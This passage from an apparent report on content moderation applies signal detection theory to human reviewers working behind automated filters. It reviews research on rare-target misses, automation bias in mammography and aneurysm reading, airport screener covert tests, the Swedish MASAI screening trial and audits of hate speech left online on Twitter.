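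Every group made the right decision 75% to 80% of the time. The groups that saw rewritten phrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments, so softening the language didn't seem to make them harder to spot. People who used the system also rated the comments as less severe. That could be a problem in a queue where severity decides whether a case goes to a specialist, because a milder paraphrase of a threat might make it seem less urgent.

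The system didn't reduce tiredness or negative emotions compared with the original comments, although people said in interviews that it gave them time to prepare for what they were about to read. One session may be too short to show a benefit that builds up over months, or people may like the system even though it does little for them. Other attempts to protect moderators' mood have had mixed results. Pleasant videos during breaks helped people labelling footage of car accidents, but cute and relaxing pictures didn't help people moderating abusive text.

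### When most of the flags are false

Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after many false ones, is a familiar risk in network security. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how analysts in that field have to investigate large numbers of automated alerts, most of them false. In the worked example's moderation queue, about eleven of every twelve flagged items are harmless.

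Alert fatigue is partly the low-prevalence effect, but it can also be specific to one source of alerts. A reviewer may learn that the weapons classifier mostly flags people talking about video games and start closing its flags after a glance, while still reading every suicide flag carefully. This can happen to someone who is well rested and not upset by the work.

Comparing how often reviewers miss test items in each category would help a company tell alert fatigue from ordinary tiredness. If reviewers miss more in categories with many false flags, even at the start of a shift, alert fatigue is the more likely cause and longer breaks won't help much. The test items would have to be equally difficult in each category, because the categories with the most false flags may also have the most ambiguous content.

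A more precise filter deals with the cause of these misses by making harmful items less rare in the queue. If the filter in the worked example flagged half as many harmless items and just as many harmful ones, the share of harmful items in the queue would rise from 8.3% to about 15%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who was trying to minimize errors would then catch about 56% of the harmful items instead of 42%. The real gain might be smaller, because the false flags that a better filter removes are probably the ones reviewers found easiest to dismiss.

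## Experiments on reviewers who see the machine's verdict

Reviewers can also trust a filter too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the machine's errors. People make an omission error when they overlook something because the machine didn't mark it, as when a moderator skims a conversation because it has a low score and misses a threat. Accepting something that the machine marked wrongly is a commission error. For example, a moderator might ban a novelist because the software labelled a scene from a thriller as planned violence.

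*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking a machine less carefully than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both in terms of attention, whereas other researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A moderator with a quota is in a similar position, because time saved on an item the software rates as harmless can go to the next item.

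### Four ways to word a message

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested what happens when software gives a verdict beside an image without pointing to anything in it. In four experiments, 152 students at the University of Warwick each looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. None were radiologists, but they had to pass a short training test first. The supposed software was right 67% of the time, flagging 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. The students knew it could be wrong but not how often. They had to confirm every answer, so hasty key presses probably explain few of their misses.

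| Students | Message on flagged images | Message on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, students missed cancers more often when the software had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms on healthy images when it had. The messages strongly affected the students' criterion, but d′ did not reliably differ between flagged and unflagged images.

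Students missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the flagged ones did. The gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was also much wider, so people may search less after reading "Cancer Absent" than after seeing no message. False alarms were about the same in all four experiments. Students missed the fewest cancers with "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics.

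The case for that version isn't very strong. With "Cancer Likely" on flagged images only, students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar can't explain why. The versions were also tested in separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. No group worked without messages, so the results don't show whether any message was better than none.

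Some of what looks like excessive trust is a sensible use of information. Of the flagged images, 18% contained a cancer, compared with 5% of the others. Without any messages, someone with a d′ of 2 who wanted to make as few errors as possible would catch 46% of the cancers. With the messages, they would catch 60% of the flagged cancers and 51% overall. They would catch only 33% of the cancers the software missed, down from 46%, even though they were using the software correctly.

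### Stopping at the circled letter

Software that points to a particular spot can also make people stop searching too soon. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had people look for a T among Ls, behind visual noise designed to resemble breast tissue. Each of the 163 people included in the results searched 300 displays, a third of which contained a T.

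Two of the three groups saw a red circle around one letter in every display with a T and in half of the displays without a T. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. The third group saw no circles. The table shows how often each group missed the T.

| Group | Circle on the T | Circle on an L | All displays with a T |
|---|---|---|---|
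| Mostly right circles | 11% | 58% | 22% |
| Mostly wrong circles | 16% | 38% | 33% |
| No circles | – | – | 37% |

Misplaced circles seriously hurt performance only when circles were usually right. People in that group also gave up sooner on displays with a circle but no T, after 3.3 seconds compared with 4.4 seconds in the group without circles. Moher and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Drew and colleagues, in which people looked at less of a display when it had such marks.

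Stopping early was partly reasonable. When circles were usually right, finding an L inside one left only a 20% chance of a T elsewhere, compared with 43% when circles were usually wrong and 33% without circles. If people had adjusted their criterion to these odds, the earlier formulas suggest that they would have missed about 50% of the Ts outside the circle when circles were usually right and 30% when circles were usually wrong. They actually missed 58% and 38%. This calculation is rough, since a search involves more than setting a criterion, but it suggests that misplaced circles made both groups miss more Ts than the odds justified.

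Highlighting in a moderator's review screen could work the same way. Suppose the software highlights the question about how far a rifle shot carries, and the moderator decides it's research for a thriller. They may then close the conversation without reading the questions about where the former employer parks. This is more likely if the highlighted passages have usually been the ones that mattered.

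### A score beside the post

A moderator may also see a label for the suspected kind of harm. In *Conditional probability modulates visual search efficiency*, people who knew a target's probable colour searched more efficiently for targets of that colour and less efficiently for the others. They showed no sign of using these odds unless the researchers explained them. The experiments measured search efficiency, so they don't show how many targets a wrong hint would make people miss. But a label reading "suspected self-harm" might well make a moderator slower to notice a threat to someone else in the same conversation.

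With a numerical score, the moderator knows how likely an item is to be harmful, much as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers knew from announcements how common the tools were. Suppose the worked example's queue contains 2,000 high-scoring items, of which 600 are harmful, and 8,890 low-scoring items, of which 300 are harmful. The table shows what reviewers with a d′ of 2 would catch if they tried to make as few errors as possible, assuming they judge high-scoring and low-scoring items equally well.

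| What the reviewer does | High-scoring harm caught | Low-scoring harm caught | Total caught, of 900 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without seeing scores | 42% | 42% | 377 | 138 |
| Gives the scores their proper weight | 72% | 25% | 505 | 140 |
| Passes low-scoring items unread | 72% | 0% | 431 | 108 |

Seeing the filter's scores makes reviewers much more accurate overall, but worse at catching harmful items that the filter scored low. A reviewer who never reads the low-scoring items still catches more harm, and raises fewer false alarms, than one who reads everything without scores. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see the improvement but miss the decline on low-scoring items.

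In the versions of Patterson and Kunar's experiment that showed a message on every image, students missed more cancers. Showing moderators a score on every item is similar. A company could show only high scores, but moderators would probably soon realise that an item without a score has a low one.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Experts are also vulnerable to bad suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

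| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the radiologists substantially but not completely. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggested rating that was too high.

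A wrong rating can overstate or understate how suspicious a mammogram looks, so these percentages are not miss rates. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The gap therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones.

A newer study in *Radiology* does compare readers with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 false negatives and 14 false positives from the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers using AI caught a median of 39% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 71% without AI. With AI, they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they seem to have searched less thoroughly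 as well as demanded more evidence.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a reviewer seeing a low score beside a harmful post, and the effect is large. However, the result rests on only 14 missed cancers, and the AI was wrong far more often than a useful product would be. Readers may have become wary of the AI because it erred so often, in which case a better product could mislead them even more when it failed.

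Experts may be better at resisting false positives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they worked alone. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The difference from the mammogram results could also reflect how easy the errors were to spot, since a radiologist can check a marked artery directly but has to search the whole image for an unmarked cancer.

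### Advice from language models

A language model can give a moderator a risk estimate with a paragraph of reasons. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how such estimates affect trainee radiologists in simulated breast-imaging cases. Wrong estimates made the trainees significantly worse at deciding how to manage the patient, but did not reliably make them worse at choosing the right BI-RADS category. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

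The corresponding mistake in moderation would be for a reviewer to recognise a threat but close the case because the model rated the risk as low. A company wouldn't detect this mistake if it tested only whether its reviewers could label content correctly.

It isn't clear whether language models cause more automation bias than older software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests they might, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. But none of the studies it found tested this directly. A model's written explanation might also help reviewers, because a moderator who reads that a conversation is "fiction, because it has named characters" can check for the characters.

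### When the help outweighs the harm

An aid that misleads people on some items can still help overall. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, the group whose circles were mostly right found 78% of the Ts, compared with 63% for the group without circles, and false alarms did not reliably change. The group's d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.9. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result in pathology, where an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

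Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for how much a person and a machine could gain by working together. If their evidence is independent and the person weights it correctly, then

$$d'_{\text{together}}=\sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{person}}+d'^{\,2}_{\text{machine}}}$$

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a machine score with a d′ of 1.5 would reach 2.5 together. The gain shrinks if both rely on the same clues. A reviewer gains nothing by ignoring the score, and can do worse than they would alone by giving it too much weight.

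In research on older mammography software, the benefit was smaller than the laboratory results might suggest. Taylor and Potts (2008), as summarised by Patterson and Kunar, pooled two meta-analyses and found no significant difference in cancer detection between one reader with software and two readers without it. Differences between the screening programmes may have affected the comparison. Since two readers generally find more cancers than one, this is a fairly good result for the software. But it doesn't show that the readers found cancers the software had missed, and a reviewer behind a filter needs to find what the filter misses.

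People also sometimes trust machines too little. In a large screening trial, radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than the AI's, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. A moderator who shared this distrust would probably accept fewer wrong flags but would also dismiss some correct ones.

### Which remedies reduced misses

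One possible remedy is to have people judge an item before they see the machine's verdict. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this with students who searched 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement. Of these mammograms, 10% contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60% of those, marked the wrong place in 20%, and was absent in the other 20%.

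Students missed 29% of the cancers when the box appeared together with the mammogram, and 21% when they gave a first answer before seeing the box, with no reliable rise in false alarms. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) used the same kind of red box to test another remedy, warning people about the machine's errors. The table shows how each remedy affected misses.

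| Remedy | Box on the cancer | Box in the wrong place | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then always see the box | More misses (11% against 6%) | Fewer misses | No reliable change |
| Judge first, then choose whether to see it | More misses | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Mild warning, cancers common | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Strong warning, cancers in 50% of images | No reliable change | Fewer misses | No reliable change |
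| Strong warning, cancers in 10% of images | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |

None of the remedies reliably reduced misses when the software had marked nothing. This is the most worrying result for moderation, because it suggests that reviewers would still overlook harm in a conversation the software had not highlighted. Judging first helped mainly when the box was in the wrong place. Students may have taken the box as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer without finding the cancer. Kunar did not ask them to point to it, so a correct "present" could have been a guess.

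The students' second look lasted about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they didn't search again thoroughly. The extra misses when the box correctly marked a cancer suggest that some students stuck to their original answer even then. Kunar also discusses an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of an image on their first search when they knew that the software would check it afterwards.

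When the second step was optional, students chose to see the software's marks in only 34% of cases. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). If a moderation team lets reviewers choose whether to see the score, many probably won't open it.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Having reviewers judge before they see the machine's verdict therefore doesn't guarantee an independent second check, because some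 defer to the machine afterwards.

The strong warning told students that the marks were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. Kunar and Watson compared these students with others they had told to use the marks, so the encouragement may explain as much of the difference as the warning does. The warning reduced false alarms whether cancers were common or rare, but it reduced misses only when cancers were common, and the harm moderators look for is usually rare. Warnings do not always protect experts either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

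Kunar and Watson's warnings didn't include an error rate, so their results don't show whether stating the exact figure would work better. Moher and colleagues gave no accuracy figure either, but people adapted to the circles anyway. Those whose circles were mostly wrong checked the rest of the display about as thoroughly as people without circles. Experiencing a machine's errors may persuade people more than being warned about them, but reviewers get that experience only if someone shows them what the machine missed.

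In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with mammograms, radiologists' decisions closely followed the AI's suggestions regardless of how much explanation they received. Trying to make other radiologists feel more positive or negative about AI did not significantly change their errors, and neither did experience with such tools. A pilot could easily miss a modest benefit from explanations, but this one gives a company little reason to rely on them to correct automation bias.

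A company could combine a judge-first rule with a second review whenever the moderator and the score disagree. Kunar suggests something similar for mammograms, with another person deciding the disputed cases. In the worked example, reviewers who gave the scores their proper weight would dismiss 1,461 high-scoring items, of which 169 (about one in nine) would be harmful. They would also dismiss 8,783 low-scoring items, of which 225 (about one in 39) would be harmful. Rechecking the first group is much more efficient, but it would miss the 225 harmful items in the second group, which the reviewer and the filter both got wrong.

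A company could use seeded test items to find out whether a team has this problem. It would show the same kinds of harmful item to two groups of reviewers, giving one group falsely low scores and the other no scores, then compare the miss rates. With about 50 tests in each group, a rise as large as the one among mammogram readers, from 29% to 61%, would be unlikely to occur by chance. Detecting a rise of five percentage points would take well over a thousand tests in each group, and reviewers might begin to distrust the scores before the company had finished.

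## Studies of airport screeners and radiologists

Most participants in these experiments were students, who had less training than professional baggage screeners or radiologists and nothing to lose if they missed a target. Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity of targets shifted professionals' criterion about as much as novices', but most of the experiments they pooled took place in laboratories. There is less evidence from working checkpoints and clinics, and it is harder to interpret.

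### New officers at the end of their training

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013) tested 125 new US airport screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The test was part of the screeners' final evaluation, so they had good reason to try hard.

Each officer searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and the officers learned after each bag whether they were right. The fifth block went back to rare threats without feedback.

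The officers missed a larger share of the threats in the first three blocks than in the fourth, so the low-prevalence effect occurred despite their training. In the fifth block, they found more threats than in the first three and were more willing to call a bag dangerous. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, treats this as some evidence that bursts of frequent targets are useful at airports. The review team had not yet been able to try them in radiology.

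The comparison with the fourth block is flawed because the officers got feedback in that block as well as more threats. The fifth block is easier to compare with the first three because the conditions were the same. But the officers had searched more bags by then, and practice may explain part of the improvement. One block is also much shorter than a shift.

In a search task run by Mitroff's team at Duke University, TSA officers found targets more accurately than people from the university but took longer, according to Security Magazine's *Study Says TSA Screeners are Slow, but Accurate* (2013). Mitroff attributed the officers' accuracy to a more methodical search, which could come from training, experience, or the kind of person who takes the job. Strict selection during training probably isn't the reason, since Claims Journal (2016) reports that only about 1% of trainees wash out of the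 officers' course, partly because those who fail a part of it get remedial help. The course's instructors said that trainees find reading X-ray images the hardest part.

### Covert tests at checkpoints

The US government also sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with fake bombs and other banned items. These tests are much closer to the real job than any experiment, and screeners have done very badly in the results that have become public.

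| Tests | Attempts | Share that got through | How the figure became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2006 | 70 | 75% | Leaked to USA Today |
| Chicago O'Hare, 2006 | 75 | 60% | Leaked to USA Today |
| Several airports, reported in 2015 | 70 | 96% (67 attempts) | Leaked to ABC News |
| Several airports, reported in 2017 | Unknown | More than half | An unnamed source told ABC News |

The 2006 figures come from Police Magazine (2007). Techdirt's *'Tis The Season To Fail To Catch Contraband And Explosive Devices* covers the two later rounds and a smaller audit between them with a failure rate of 94.4%. That would be 17 failures in 18 attempts, too few to tell whether anything had changed since 2015. When ABC News asked its source in 2017 whether the new failure rate was 80%, the source said that was in the ballpark.

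None of these failure rates comes from an official publication; the official reports cover how TSA trains and assesses its officers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that TSA collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators, analyse them nationally, and track whether it was making the changes prompted by covert tests. TSA agreed to all of this. Another GAO report describes how TSA revised its training after covert tests, but notes that TSA did not look for year-to-year trends when it checked whether officers had completed their training.

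The gap in the X-ray data is surprising, because threat image projection gives airports a steady supply of seeded test items, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists measuring performance among its uses. A content company that seeds its queue with test items could likewise easily accumulate thousands of results that nobody has compiled.

Peltier and Becker cite the 2015 figure as a 95% miss rate for baggage screeners, next to a 30% rate for radiologists. But a covert test counts as a failure whenever the item gets through, for whatever reason, so the figure doesn't measure human detection alone. The 2017 source blamed "screeners, their equipment or their procedures" without saying how much each contributed. A 96% failure rate could mean that the machines showed officers every item and officers missed nearly all of them, or that the machines revealed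 only 5% of the items and officers caught most of those.

ABC News described one attempt in 2015 in which the error was fairly clearly human. A tester set off the metal detector, but the officers who then searched him by hand missed the fake bomb taped to his back and cleared him. It isn't public how many of the 67 failures were like this one.

The testers also had advantages that most smugglers lack. John Pistole, who ran TSA until the end of 2014, called them "super terrorists" because they knew the agency's procedures and could hide items accordingly. The tests are therefore a better measure of how well checkpoints detect well-informed opponents than of how well they detect passengers who forgot they were carrying a knife. The difference between the 2006 and 2015 results might reflect better concealment as much as worse screening.

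### Known cancers in an ordinary working day

Evidence about radiologists is much better, mainly because of an experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the hospital's normal screening work over nine months, with invented names and matching records. Fifty showed a cancer that a biopsy had confirmed, or one visible in hindsight on a scan taken a year or two before the diagnosis. The other 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

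Fourteen breast radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which cases had been inserted. The software identified an inserted case only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. Each inserted case went to one radiologist, and each radiologist saw seven or eight on average. The inserted cases, which were added slowly, raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

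Nine months after the last of these cases, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. The table shows the error rates Evans and colleagues found, with the d′ and criterion calculated from them using the earlier formulas.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% (not a reliable difference) |
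| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists missed two and a half times as many of the same cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, as they did when it was more common. Like the volunteers, they seem to have demanded more evidence when cancer was rare. Their d′ also looks lower in the clinic, which doesn't fit the usual pattern, but with only 50 cancers, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

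The radiologists raised their criterion by only about 0.4 between the laboratory and the clinic, whereas someone trying to make as few errors as possible would have raised it by nearly 3. By the earlier formula, they were treating a missed cancer as roughly 80 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure is rough, but it suggests that a profession that takes misses very seriously can resist most of the tendency to flag fewer targets when they are rare. A moderation team scored on the percentage of decisions it gets right probably can't do the same.

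Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in ways other than rarity. They argue that a rival explanation would have to make people miss more when they thought they were doing their real job than when they knew they were in an experiment. Greater motivation on the job should make them miss less.

The consequences of a false alarm would meet that requirement, though. In the clinic, a radiologist who reports something suspicious brings a worried woman back for more tests. A false alarm in the laboratory has no such consequence, so radiologists can report findings they are less sure of. Being watched may also have made them more careful. Some of the 18-point gap may well come from these differences.

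Other studies of professionals also suggest that rarity affects their judgments. The 2016 review describes the same pattern in cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears. Evans and colleagues also discuss laboratory work by Gur and colleagues, who varied how common abnormalities were and found no change in how well radiologists distinguished abnormal images from normal ones. But Gur's team reanalysed the data and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence, in a way that fits a shift in criterion.

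Wolfe discussed the Boston experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* and suggested that rarity might explain about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. He cautioned against taking 30% as the hospital's own miss rate, since the researchers had picked the cases for the study. The same caution applies to the estimate of half, because the set included cancers that another radiologist had already missed, and these may be more sensitive to a change in criterion than obvious ones.

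The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. If each reader had missed a random 12% of the cancers, all six would have found any given cancer 46% of the time, or about seven in 15. So the cancers missed in the clinic seem to have been no harder to find than average, and a colleague of the radiologist who missed one would probably have caught it.

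### The Swedish trial

Errors like these are a good argument for double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram separately and discuss the cases they disagree on. Sweden and much of the rest of Europe screen this way. Double reading works but takes a lot of radiologists' time, and a Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software could save some of it. In 2023 Lång and colleagues reported the first results, in 2025 Hernström and colleagues reported the full set of cancers found at screening, and in 2026 Gommers and colleagues reported the cancers that appeared afterwards.

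The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier mammograms the software also marked suspicious areas.

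| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. This is better than one might have expected, given how readily radiologists in experiments followed wrong suggestions. The software must have misled some readers in the trial too, but the benefits outweighed those errors.

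Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. This is why interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter so much. They include cancers that a radiologist missed and fast-growing tumours that weren't there at the time of screening.

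The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. It shows that one radiologist with software does about as well as two without on this measure, but doesn't settle whether the combination does better. The drop of 11 interval cancers is much smaller than the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Most of those 76 probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Finding them early may still have helped many of the women, but it will take longer to tell.

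The trial calculates sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the number of interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. A content service can do the same calculation with user reports to get an upper limit on its recall, but far more of the misses come to light in cancer screening. A woman whose fast-growing cancer was missed will usually find out within a couple of years, and a cancer registry will record it.

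Even this measure undercounts the cancers that both groups missed. A slow-growing cancer that the readers overlooked may cause no symptoms before the next screening. If that screening finds it, it is counted as a detection there and never as a miss at the earlier one.

### Which cancers each one missed

Software and radiologists complement each other most when they miss different cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for cancers on which the two had disagreed. They ran a commercial AI system on 1,829 mammograms, 421 of which showed cancer, from six European centres. Radiologists had already read the mammograms for other studies, without AI. The researchers ended up with 15 cancers that the software had missed and 11 that radiologists had missed. Fourteen other radiologists then examined all 26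 without knowing whether the software or radiologists had missed each one.

| | Missed by the software | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 15 | 11 |
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Later readers saw no lesion | 29% of readings | 16% of readings |
| Later readers thought cancer very likely | 20% of readings | 32% of readings (not a reliable difference) |

The cancers that radiologists had missed were more than twice as large as those the software had missed, and later readers were more likely to see something there. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had often overlooked them. The software's misses look more like errors of judgement, because it had scored those cancers below the threshold for suspicion, in some cases only just below.

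If that's right, it helps to explain the Swedish result. A machine doesn't get tired or stop searching early, so it can flag a large tumour that a radiologist missed. The radiologist may recognise a small one that the software scored slightly too low. The Boston experiment also fits this explanation, since its radiologists missed cancers that their colleagues found easily.

But 26 cancers are weak evidence for any theory. Ten of the 11 that radiologists had missed came from one centre, in Padua, and van Winkel and colleagues couldn't say why. A cancer counted as missed by radiologists if just one of its readers had passed it, even if others had caught it. The 14 later readers often disagreed with each other. They also knew the cases were probably difficult, which may have made them more likely to suspect cancer.

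A more basic limit is that the comparison can't measure how often the software and radiologists miss the same cancer, which the earlier formula needs to calculate how much harm gets past both stages. The researchers chose only cancers on which the software and at least one radiologist disagreed, so a cancer that the software and every radiologist missed could not be among the 26. The comparison does show that the two sets of errors aren't identical.

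### Why this worked, and what moderation lacks

MASAI is probably the best evidence that a machine and a human can screen well together for something rare. Its results may not carry over to content filters backed by human reviewers, because the Swedish arrangement differs from a moderation queue in several ways. One is that a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. The software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too, so someone could still notice a cancer that the software had underrated.

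To copy this design, the service in the worked example would have to send all 1,000,000 items to one reviewer and the 10,890 flagged ones to a second. That is about 93 times as much reading as its reviewers do now. The trial doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring mammograms, which would resemble moderation.

The readers were also specialists. A breast radiologist can find a tumour that the software missed and recognise a spot it marked as harmless. Some reviewers at AI companies have specialist training too, but a moderator a few weeks into the job is more like the inexperienced radiologists, who did worst when the software's advice was wrong.

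Radiologists also find out fairly soon whether they were right. A biopsy settles most suspicious cases within weeks, and cancers diagnosed between screenings reveal many of the misses. With these confirmed results, developers can train software, hospitals can choose a sensible threshold, and researchers can count missed cancers. But a company that dismisses a worrying conversation may never learn whether the user meant it. If the man asking about his former employer's car never does anything, the reviewer might have been right to dismiss the conversation, or the man might have changed his mind.

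Finally, tumours can't adapt to the screening software to get a score of 4. Next year's cancers will look much like this year's, so a miss rate measured in one group of women is a fair guide to the next. The testers at US checkpoints knew the officers' procedures and planned around them, and 67 of their 70 attempts succeeded. The equipment, setting and stakes were also different, so the gap between that figure and the Swedish one can't be attributed to the adversary alone. But a company can learn very little from a mammography miss rate about how often its reviewers will miss content from people who have worked out what its filter looks for.

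## Audits and records of content moderation

Outsiders can measure how much of the content still online on a social network breaks its rules, but they cannot insert known cases into its reviewers' work the way the Boston researchers did with mammograms. Two audits published in 2026 measured how much of the content still online on Twitter and Bluesky broke the rules.

### One day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). They drew samples in eight languages and further English samples from four countries, totalling 540,000 tweets. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's own hate speech rules.

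On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 0.025% were both hateful and violent. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users may have deleted some of the other 20% themselves. The only removals that were certainly Twitter's were the 8.6% of hateful tweets posted by accounts it had suspended.

Twitter was much tougher on scams and adult content than on hateful tweets. After adjusting for differences between tweets and accounts, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was at most a few points.

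The researchers couldn't see which tweets a filter had flagged or a person had read, so the 80% isn't a miss rate for Twitter's reviewers. The removal rates suggest that reviewers never saw most of the tweets. Of the hateful tweets that all three annotators had recognised, 20.4% were gone, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had recognised. Reviewers who had read them would presumably have removed the obvious ones more often. But the groups contained only 103 and 169 tweets, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

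### Good at ranking, bad at deciding

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether software could have found the hateful tweets. Of the ready-made classifiers they tried, Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for abuse, performed best in all eight languages. It ranked hateful tweets well, with about half in the top 3.2% of scores, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

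Both results occur because hate speech is rare. Among 100,000 tweets, about 290 are hateful. The 3,200 tweets with the highest scores include 145 of these, so hate is 16 times as common there as in the whole stream. The other 3,055 are not hateful, so a service that deleted every tweet above this threshold would be wrong 95% of the time. The classifier's d′ is about 1.9, close to the reviewer's in the worked example. On a test set in which half the tweets were hateful, the same threshold would have a precision of about 94%, which helps explain why such classifiers look much better on curated test sets.

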